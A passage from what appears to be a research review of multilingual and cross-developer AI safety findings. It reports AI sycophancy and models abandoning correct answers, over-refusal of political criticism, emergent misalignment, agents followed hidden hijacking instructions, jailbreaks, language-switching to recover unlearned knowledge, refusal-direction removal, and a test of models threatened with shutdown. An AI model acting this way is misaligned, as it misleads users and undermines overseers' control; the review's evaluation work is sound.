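| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The effect that Shah and colleagues call universal is universal only in the last column. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages, were about as sycophantic in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

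They chose this method so that a model's poor writing in Khmer would not distort the result, but poor reading still could. A model that understood neither reply would pick the agreeing one about half the time, and most of the rates in the last column are close to half. The gap was also nearly the same for harmless and dangerous topics (18.2 and 19.8 points for Qwen). Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training gives no extra protection on dangerous topics, but a model that can't read the prompt would produce the same pattern.

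Several models agreed with more than 70% of the dangerous prompts in languages such as Khmer and Lao, and these results need another explanation. The two replies may differ in how common their words are, which would favour one of them whether or not the model accepts the premise. Two annotators per language checked the translations and agreed with each other 90% of the time, but this does not show that the replies were equally natural.

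Shah and colleagues trace the problem to tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. In models such as Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy rates were higher in languages whose words break into more pieces. The researchers cite Sarvam-M and Gemma 3, whose tokenisers handle Indian scripts efficiently, as causal evidence. But these models also had more training data in the same languages, so the comparison can't separate the tokeniser's effect from the data's.

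### Giving in and not knowing

A model that drops its answer when a user objects may be sycophantic, or it may not have had the right answer in the first place. To separate the two, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, first asked 200 multiple-choice questions in six high-resource languages without any pressure. They then objected to the model's answers in four ways, such as telling it flatly that it was wrong or saying that most people disagreed. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that each model abandoned, averaged here over their two question sets.

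| Model | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | 57 | 54 | 63 | 55 | 49 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63 | 35 | 49 | 42 | 27 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25 | 16 | 23 | 19 | 24 | 26 |

Qwen was most accurate in English but also dropped its correct answers most often there. In Japanese, where it was least accurate, it kept them far more often. An English test would therefore overstate Qwen's sycophancy in Japanese, the opposite of what Shah and colleagues' results suggest. The two results are compatible because Shah and colleagues mainly compare well-resourced languages with the rest, while the Qwen experiment compares only well-resourced languages. The first also measures endorsement of an opinion, and the second measures abandonment of a correct answer.

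If every change of answer is counted, Llama gave in on 65% of trials with one of the question sets, mostly on questions it had first answered wrongly. More knowledge of the language might fix that, but it would not obviously fix Qwen's behaviour in English. Telling the models to stand firm helped less than telling them to reason step by step or to work through the question in English first.

The kind of pressure also mattered. GPT-5.4 mini abandoned 39% and 48% of its correct answers on the two question sets when the user flatly said it was wrong, and between 13% and 18% under the other three kinds of pressure. These rates varied more across kinds of pressure than across languages, so a finding based on one kind of objection in English may not hold for other kinds, even in English.

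Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, tested three older models on 353 opinions from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with 3% of them in English and 21% in Arabic. GPT-4o mini agreed with 18% in English and 45% in Arabic. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with 11% in English, 43% in French and 2% in Portuguese.

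These results show that a model's stated opinions depend on the language, but they are weak evidence about sycophancy. The prompt attributes each opinion to a friend of the user and asks for the model's stance. A model that agrees with a tweet may already hold that view, and the test did not check whether it would also agree with the opposite opinion. Gemini's gap between Portuguese (7 agreements) and Spanish (123) is also suspiciously large for two such similar languages, and may come from how GPT-4o translated the question.

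These three groups all examined finished models, so none of them tested whether training against sycophancy in English also reduces it in other languages.

### Moral judgements

Basu, Kolari and Yu (2025) wrote 500 English questions for *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* and translated them with Google Translate into Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Five models answered them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers from 1 to 5 against a rubric. A fifth of the questions asked for moral judgements, such as whether one should always tell the truth. The others concerned stereotypes, the law, and two kinds of disguised harmful request.

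On the moral questions, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all averaged between 4.98 and 4.99 out of 5, which leaves almost no room for differences between languages to appear. The rubric also rewards a well-justified answer, so two models that reached opposite verdicts could both score 5. Huang, Lu and Cai compared the verdicts themselves, which is a better test of whether moral judgements carry over between languages. The eight models they tested mostly kept their own pattern of judgement across six languages.

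On the disguised requests, models scored higher in Hindi and Swahili than in the high-resource languages. Basu and colleagues suggest that models working in Hindi or Swahili react to harmful words and refuse, while in a language they know well they follow the cover story and are fooled by it. These scores contradict their conclusion that safety mechanisms are reliable in English and often fail to transfer to other languages. The choice of judge also affects the scores. On a sample of answers, Qwen 3 graded half a point lower than Gemini on average, and GPT-5 graded 0.6 points higher than Gemini.

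When asked the legal questions in Chinese, Qwen3 answered as if the user were in China and cited only Chinese law, so someone asking from Singapore or Toronto would get the wrong law.

### Values and the language of the question

The values in a model's answers come partly from its training text, which is mostly English and mostly Western. Tao and colleagues (2024) compared GPT models with survey respondents from many countries and, according to Aldahlawi and colleagues, found that the models' answers were closest to those of Western, Protestant societies. Adding cultural context to the prompt brought the answers closer to the target culture in about 75% of cases. Aldahlawi and colleagues also cite Aksoy (2025), who studied moral reasoning in eight languages and found that models sometimes reflected local values but often defaulted to Anglo-American norms.

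Training a model in another language may not be enough to change this. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) cites a finding by Naous and colleagues that even models trained only on Arabic text lean towards Western culture, perhaps because much Arabic text on the web carries Western content. The paper also considers two explanations for why political opinions trained into a model in English carry over to other Western languages. English may act as the model's first language and dominate the rest, or the languages may be linked closely enough that training in any one would shift all the others. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations, but only the second would let a developer correct a bias across languages by training in, say, Spanish.

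Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) provides the fullest evidence on how one developer's models change with the language. Anthropic sampled 309,815 real conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task, split evenly among three models and the 20 most common languages on its site. Claude itself labelled which of 339 values, such as accuracy or encouragement, were present in each conversation. A statistical method then reduced these values to four axes by grouping those that tend to appear together.

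| Axis | Languages at each end |
|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Most deference in Arabic, most caution in English |
| Warmth or rigour | Most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, most rigour in English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Most depth in English, most brevity in Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Most candour in Dutch, most execution (a polished, confident answer) in Indonesian |

Anthropic's researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so the differences are not simply due to Arabic speakers asking for different things. They give the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. Warmth and rigour varied a good deal between languages, and more than deference and caution, the axis closest to refusal and sycophancy.

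The four axes together capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. Claude also produced the labels, and if the labelling model mistakes customary Arabic courtesies for warmth, part of the difference would be in the labels and not in how Arabic speakers experience the answers. However, the Arabic result fits what Aldahlawi and colleagues found with a much older Claude model and an entirely different method.

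Anthropic does not know what causes the differences, or how many of them to remove. Speakers of different languages have different ideas of politeness, and a model that answered everyone like a blunt English-speaking reviewer would also be imposing a value. It is plainly a fault if a model refuses to give bomb instructions less reliably in some languages than in others, but it may not be a fault if its warmth varies.

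Stereotypes are closer to an ordinary safety question. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on 19,600 completions by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and Swahili. The rate of stereotyped answers differed between the languages by up to 12 points on some subjects. GPT-5.2 refused 169 English prompts and no Swahili ones. More than half of the paired prompts got answers that differed in meaning, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two English answers to the same prompt differ.

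Models can respond differently depending on which country a request is about, even when the language stays the same. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which used only English prompts, found that ten models refused 14% of requests for material criticising governments that tolerate criticism, and 34% of requests for material criticising governments that punish it.

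### Agents that read web pages

An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to open web pages or run programs, so it can go wrong both when it decides to use a tool and when it answers with what it found. To separate these two kinds of failure, Nawal and colleagues took 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that directly helps with the harmful aim, and changed the language of the request, the page and the required answer one at a time. They tested ten models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

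When the page stayed in English, the models opened it for 46.9% of the harmful requests in English and 67.4% of those in the other languages. The average rose for every model. Opening a page is not harmful in itself, so the next table gives the approximate percentage of all requests for which a model opened the page and then gave a harmful answer, calculated from the two rates that Nawal and colleagues report for each model.

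| Models | English | Chinese | Swahili | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open-weight, 3–14 billion parameters | 39 | 40 | 48 | 47 |
| Two open-weight, 27–31 billion parameters | 19 | 30 | 25 | 24 |
| Four closed | 18 | 30 | 37 | 55 |

The closed models opened the page least often in English and most often in Igbo. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened it for 21% of the requests in English and 77% in Igbo, and a larger share of its answers after opening the page were harmful in Igbo. The smallest models also opened the page more often in Igbo, by about 30 percentage points, but a smaller share of their answers after that were harmful, mainly because the models had not understood the request.

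Nawal and colleagues found that the closed models opened the page for about 95% of harmless summary requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so the models were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo. Poor translation doesn't explain the rise. When the researchers kept only the Igbo requests that passed their strictest check of meaning, the increase across all ten models was still 23 percentage points, compared with 27.5 without that filter.

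The other changes had smaller effects. Translating only the web page made no consistent difference. Requiring the closed models to answer in the page's language instead of English raised the share of harmful answers from 50.3% to 57.4%, with most of the increase in Chinese and Hindi. Translating the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions made these models open the page 6 to 12 percentage points more often. Most companies that build products for Hindi speakers could avoid this increase by leaving the instructions in English.

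These results make it harder to generalise from the small language gaps that leading models show on MultiJail, which tests conversations without tools. However, none of the closed models tested here (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1) was among the thirteen that Lee and colleagues tested on MultiJail. Someone would have to run the newer models as agents to find out whether their gaps stay small.

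Agents that do legitimate work need multilingual tests too, and translation can make these tests unreliable as well. *MAPS* (2025) describes a benchmark that translates the tasks of existing agent tests into eleven languages and leaves the agents' code unchanged, so that only the language varies. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, human reviewers rated 91% of the German tasks and 88% of the Japanese ones answerable. An agent could therefore lose about a tenth of its score in Japanese because some of the translated tasks can't be answered.

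### Knowledge removed in one language

A model that refuses a dangerous request still has the knowledge to answer it. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge by retraining the model until it behaves as if it had never seen the material. If the removal works only in the language used for retraining, anyone can recover the knowledge by asking in another language.

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested this on a scale that no refusal test approaches, with 174 combinations of language and script. They taught models from three open-weight families new material, much of it about invented authors, in one of 27 languages at a time. They then removed part of it in the same language and looked for what remained in the others. The measure of what remains is

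R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

where p_FT is the probability the model gives to the correct answer after learning the fact, p_U the probability after unlearning, and p_O the probability in a comparison model that never learned it. Suppose the three values are 0.85, 0.09 and 0.05. Then R is 0.04/0.80, so 5% of the access remains. If they are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 in another language, half of it remains.

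To make the comparison fair, Skow and colleagues stopped each run once it had removed about 95% of what the model had learned, measured in the language used for retraining. The table gives the percentage removed by three unlearning methods, rounded to whole numbers. A value above 100 means the model became less likely to give the correct answer than a model that had never learned it.

| Method | Same language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
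|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100 | 91 | 64 | 18 | 75 |
| SimNPO | 97 | 91 | 82 | 30 | 49 |
| GradDiff | 100 | 96 | 111 | 71 | 26 |

RMU appears to remove all access in the language it was applied in, but three quarters of the access remains in the worst language. GradDiff leaves the least behind, but it also overshoots. Most of the languages where removal worked worst are low-resource, though Russian and Chinese also appear regularly among them.

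The percentages can overstate the leak, because much less had leaked into the other languages to begin with. Learning a fact raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 on average in the language of learning, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by just 0.09 when the answer was too, and a third of 0.09 is only 0.03. In single cases, though, the leak can still be large. After unlearning with Hindi questions in Latin letters, a model gave the correct answer with a probability below 0.001 to a question in that form, and 0.955 to the same question in the usual Hindi script. Unlearning in English was incomplete even in English, since rewording a question brought back some of the facts.

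Retraining in every language would close more of these gaps, but it did more damage to the knowledge the models should keep. Skow and colleagues instead developed a way to choose a few languages from which the removal of knowledge is likely to spread furthest. Compared with their baseline method for choosing languages, it reduced the access that remained in the other languages by 8% to 27%. The experiments used small models and mostly invented facts that the models had just learned. Knowledge about weapons that a large model learned from thousands of documents in many languages may be harder to remove.

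### Emergent misalignment, deception and written reasoning

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained a model only to write insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious advice and claimed that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, neither of which was related to the code. They call this emergent misalignment. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* tests whether it crosses languages. After harmful training in English, models from the small Tiny Aya family (3.35 billion parameters) became misaligned to some degree in all eight languages tested, including Hausa and Yoruba. The effect was strongest in languages whose internal representations overlapped most with a shared "misalignment direction".

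If this holds more widely, the shared mechanisms that carry English safety training into other languages also carry emergent misalignment. The evidence is thin, because it does not appear consistently across models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect consistently after training on insecure code. A result from one small model family in eight languages is weak evidence of whether a large model would behave the same way.

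None of the work above on sycophancy, agents or unlearning measured deception, or whether models behave better when they notice they are being tested. Its results in other languages therefore neither support nor contradict English findings about these behaviors.

Many developers hope to catch such behaviour by having another model read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Published tests of these monitors outside English are hard to find, but *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) cites studies of whether the reasoning stays in the user's language and whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. The same paper attributes much of models' weakness at reasoning in languages other than English to misunderstanding the question before the reasoning starts. In those cases, the reasoning a monitor reads might be clear but address the wrong request.

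The language of the reasoning also affects how researchers score it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a legibility measure that gives a score of 0 whenever the reasoning is in a different language from the prompt, because a monitor should flag an unexpected switch. A model that reasons in clear English about a Chinese question therefore scores 0, even though an English-speaking overseer could follow every step. The paper acknowledges that the rule may fail for models that reason mainly in one language. For such models, the measure would show worse oversight when prompts are in any other language, even if a monitor could read the reasoning just as easily.

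## Chinese-developed models

The experiments on sycophancy, agents and unlearning included models from several countries, but none was designed to test whether the developer's country affects the results. Chinese companies now make many of the models that people download and build products on. If a safety finding held only for Western-developed models, it would not apply to a growing share of the models people use.

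### Who uses them

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, many Chinese companies built their first language models on Meta's open-weight Llama, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek*. Developers around the world now use Alibaba's Qwen models, and Stanford HAI calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global competition.

Downloads of Chinese models have grown quickly but unevenly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests Chinese models for the US government. It reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, had only 10% as many first-month downloads as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, according to CAISI. So gpt-oss had at least twice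 as many first-month downloads as R1.

In June 2026, GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), was among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers more than 400. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) also reports that low prices were drawing American customers to Chinese models and that Microsoft was considering them for its own platforms.

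None of these figures measures a share of all AI use. A company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, or never use it. OpenRouter mostly attracts developers who like to switch between models, and they probably care more about price than most. Neither measure counts people who use a company's own app.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. A month later Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed it on tests of hacking ability, and in August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which NIST described as the most capable open-weight model yet for such tasks. Chinese models still trail the best closed American ones, as Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On hacking tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK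 AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for the open-weight models of 2025. Anyone who wants a very capable model on their own computers is therefore likely to consider a Chinese one.

### Qwen in the laboratory, Claude and GPT in the headlines

Published counts of which developers' models safety researchers use are hard to find, but experiments on refusal directions give some idea. Wang and colleagues, Oppong and colleagues, Upadhyaya and Sikdar, and *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* all used a Qwen model, and Ivanova used only Qwen. Alibaba publishes Qwen in sizes that a university can run, such as 7 or 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, are too large for most academic experiments on a model's activations.

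Research on how refusal works inside a model already draws on a Chinese-developed model, but much of the best-known work on deception and dangerous misuse draws on Western ones, often because Western companies test their own models or let outsiders do so. METR, an American evaluator, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. No Chinese company took part, so there is no equivalent finding for the unreleased models of DeepSeek or Alibaba.

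Chinese companies also publish less safety information that could help fill the gap. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul safety commitments, a set of international promises by AI developers, had fulfilled them, though it calls compliance patchy everywhere. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a Russian article about Chinese developers, reports that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. Without a comparable Western figure, this does not show a difference between countries, and many of the 857 were probably minor versions.

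The two bodies of research also cover different generations of models. The Chinese models now in demand are far larger than the Qwen models in the refusal experiments and often work as agents. A finding about Qwen2.5-7B may be no more likely to hold for GLM-5.3 than a finding about Llama 3.1-8B.

### DeepSeek with and without a jailbreak

In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. It sent the models overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak attached. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of these requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

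CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

CAISI is not a neutral party. Its announcement quotes the US Commerce Secretary as concluding that "American AI dominates", and its mandate is to assess "adversary" systems. The difference between 94% and 8% is too large to be a matter of presentation, but the choice of jailbreak may have affected it, and other groups have tested DeepSeek's models in other ways with a much better result. Zhang and colleagues report these unsafe-answer rates on the MultiJail requests, across ten languages:

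| Developer | Safest configuration | Least safe configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Google | 3.5% | 11.8% |
| OpenAI | 4.2% | 6.6% |
| xAI | 5.3% | 28.1% |

DeepSeek's range is narrow because its four configurations appear to be one model at four randomness settings. That model was still about as safe as Anthropic's and safer than any of OpenAI's. In the Korean study by Lee and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 was again among the riskier models.

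The presence of a jailbreak explains most of the difference between these results. Zhang and colleagues sent the MultiJail requests unmodified, while CAISI attached a jailbreak and Lee and colleagues used prompts that testers had built around one. GPT-3.5 showed the same difference between plain and jailbroken requests in 2023. A DeepSeek model can refuse almost every plain request and still comply readily with a jailbroken one.

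The results could also differ because the three tests used different DeepSeek versions. Zhang and colleagues list DeepSeek among "closed-model families", so they probably used the company's own service, which may have filters that a downloaded copy lacks. MultiJail's ten languages also leave out Yoruba, in which DeepSeek-3.2 did far worse than in English on *TukaBench*. DeepSeek's rank among its rivals depends on whether the tester imitates an ordinary user or an attacker, and on the language used.

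Most early safety tests of DeepSeek-R1 were in English, although the company's home market reads Chinese.

### GLM-5.2 and the question of filters

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is its most detailed public report on a Chinese model's safeguards. The evaluators downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers. They used a compressed version, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. They then checked that it reproduced Z.ai's published scores.

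CAISI tested hijacking with 31 published attacks. It combined four malicious tasks with three hiding places (emails, calendar events and documents) and used separate trials to find the attack that worked best for each of the twelve combinations. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program to search for new attacks for one malicious task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models in the test but fewer than the closed American ones.

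This result is much better than DeepSeek's ten months earlier, though the improvement can't be measured exactly because the two tests may have used different attacks. Still, a conclusion in 2025 that Chinese models are a dozen times easier to hijack would have been wrong about GLM-5.2 for any attack in public circulation.

To test for misuse, CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking and sent them both unmodified and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed, and so less useful to an attacker. With only 30 requests, each one changes the refusal rate by more than three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

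GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a web browser's code, with up to 300 messages per task. The tasks had no openly malicious framing, and security staff do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is, so not refusing them is partly a choice about which customers to serve. The case for refusing is stronger for sensitive biology questions, which GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models.

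CAISI tested the American and Chinese models with different safeguards. Model-level safeguards are the refusals a model learned in safety training. System-level safeguards are separate programs a company runs around the model, such as filters that block questions about dangerous biology. CAISI tested Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with both, because the public gets both. It tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 with model-level safeguards only, because someone who downloads these models gets no other safeguards.

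That is a sensible way to compare what two customers would experience. But it can't show whether Z.ai trained its model's refusals less carefully than Anthropic did, since part of the American advantage may come from the filters. CAISI could settle this fairly easily by putting the same 30 hacking requests and the biology questions to the versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters switched off, which it already used to measure the models' abilities.

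Refusal rates also matter less for models that people can download, because users can remove the refusals, for instance by suppressing the refusal direction in a model's activations. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. Users can also remove refusals from the U.S. models gpt-oss and Llama, so for a determined attacker, whether a model can be downloaded matters more than where it was developed.

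### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two later tests measured ability, and their results could easily be mistaken for a comparison of safety. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

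Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the task, but it was less capable in this test than the closed American models. Its refusal rate can't be compared with theirs because the institutes had switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The network also had no defenders, and nothing penalised the model for setting off alarms.

Anzen Research, an independent auditor of models, tested Kimi K3's behaviour rather than its abilities, using two configurations. The rates of misaligned behaviour and persuasion differed several-fold between them. Some of the refusal figures also reflected the hosting company's filters rather than the model. Because configuration alone can change results this much, a modest difference between a Chinese and an American model, each measured in one configuration, is weak evidence of anything about their countries.

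Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese company had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The training is built into the downloaded model, but the screening and monitoring systems apply only if the user chooses to run them.

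Tests after release found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters story, describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model refused none of the hacking tasks and completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate, non-identical assessment. Anthropic found that fairly simple techniques could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards and that the model produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own restricted Mythos model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues for restricting such models, but Irregular's finding on refusals also suggests that the safeguards are weak.

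### Comparisons that cover many developers

Concordia AI tracks models from 15 developers in China and the West, which makes its work more useful for separating countries from companies than a test of one Chinese model against a few American ones. Concordia AI's *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* covers the third quarter of 2025 and four areas: hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons, and loss of human control. Its risk index for each family of models over the preceding year followed these patterns:

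| Family | Country | Trend in the risk index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude | United States | Low and stable in all four areas |
| Grok | United States | Sharp rise in loss-of-control risk |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax | China | Early rise, then a fall in hacking, biological and chemical risks |
| Hunyuan (Tencent) | China | Steep rise in biological risk |

Each country has model families that did well and others that did badly. Averaging by country would partly hide the contrast between Qwen's improvement and Hunyuan's deterioration, and the difference between Claude and Grok.

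Scores also vary widely on the individual tests. On StrongReject, which uses 31 jailbreak methods, only 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. On one test of harmful biology questions, 15% of the models refused more than four fifths of the questions and 35% refused fewer than one fifth. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts what it elsewhere treats as true, four models scored above 80 and 30% of the models scored below 50. Because the models came from 15 developers, jailbreak resistance looks like a strength of two American companies rather than of American models in general.

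Across the whole group, open-weight and closed models scored about the same for safety, except on biology, where the open-weight models did notably worse. CAISI found the same weakness in GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese open-weight models, which suggests that their openness or their developers' priorities may explain it as well as their country of origin.

These results are a year old, and such models change a lot in a year. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reported in early 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

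The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory assesses whether each model crosses fixed lines. Its scheme has "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. A model in the green zone is fit for ordinary use with monitoring, while one in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and a controlled release. The laboratory updated its assessments in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). The scheme can place a Chinese and an American model in the same zone even if one refuses twice as often as the other, so it is better suited to release decisions than to comparing developers.

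The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, published test results for 15 Chinese models in July 2025: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Zhipu. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the institute rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. A Chinese evaluator thus found that safety varied among Chinese-developed models, and among the models of at least one company.

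CAICT withholds company names from most of its results, which makes them hard for outsiders to use. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reports that CAICT's quarterly tests in late 2024 covered nine models that handle images and seven language models, and that CAICT did not say publicly which company had which score. The first version of the test, in April 2024, included questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity, so Chinese evaluators have been looking for some of the same things as Western evaluators. Another Chinese benchmark, SuperCLUE-Safety, had gone about a year and a half without adding new models.

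Independent comparisons do not produce a national ranking either. Kerravala (2025), in *The Chinese AI Surge*, describes a red-teaming exercise in which one Chinese open-weight model matched or beat Claude and GPT on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France). The index grades companies' conduct, not their models' answers. Its seven reviewers worked mainly from public documents, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that publishes little can therefore get a low grade even if its model is good at refusing harmful requests, as DeepSeek's model was on MultiJail.

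### Chinese politics in four languages

The developer's country makes an obvious difference on topics where the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has an official line. CAISI asks models questions on these topics and measures how often their answers match that line. In 2025, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as the American models did.

CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages with an expanded set of questions. CAISI scored the model by the average percentage of the CCP's talking points that its answers agreed with. The score was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese score matched that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

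An English-only test would have measured this model's agreement with the party line at little more than a quarter of its level in Chinese. The failure is worst in one of the best-resourced languages in the world, whereas the usual concern about English tests is that they miss failures in languages with little text. Agreement was also lower in Spanish and Arabic than in English, so the amount of text can't explain the differences.

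Two causes are likely. Chinese text from inside China already reflects censorship, and a model that learns from it may repeat official positions without anyone intending it to, much as models may copy the Persian slur that the ADL studied. Chinese companies also have to satisfy domestic censorship rules, and they may train their models to comply, mainly in Chinese. American models learned from Chinese text too but repeated only a quarter as many of the narratives in CAISI's first test, so the text alone probably doesn't explain the behavior. To separate the causes, researchers would have to compare a Chinese-developed model before and after its later training, in both Chinese and English.

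Some censorship happens outside the model. The chat services of Baidu, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen block material at up to three points: when the user types a question, when the service searches the web, and when the answer appears. Sometimes the service sends a nearly complete answer to the user's device before hiding it. A tester who uses one of these services measures the model and the blocking together, while a company that downloads the same model gets only the censorship the developer trained into it.

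Political habits trained into a model may not carry over when other developers build on it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, July 2026) describes researchers who asked an open DeepSeek model about the detention of Uyghurs. It answered that there was no evidence of camps. The researchers then put the same question to a model distilled from it, meaning one trained on its output. That model answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". A single question doesn't show how often such answers differ, but it is a reason not to assume that every product built on a Chinese model has the same political habits.

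A safety test that counts every refusal as safe gives a model high marks for declining to discuss political subjects such as Xinjiang, while a test for over-refusal counts the same answers as faults. Researchers who compare Chinese and Western models on a mixed set of prompts need to separate political questions from requests for help with weapons or fraud. Otherwise, the two kinds of refusal will cancel out or add up, depending on the scoring rule.

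### Deception and awareness of tests

Researchers have begun to repeat well-known American experiments on Chinese models. Neo Research, a small laboratory in Singapore, ran one of Anthropic's tests on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. The test puts a model in fictional situations that threaten its goals or continued operation, to see whether it does something harmful in response.

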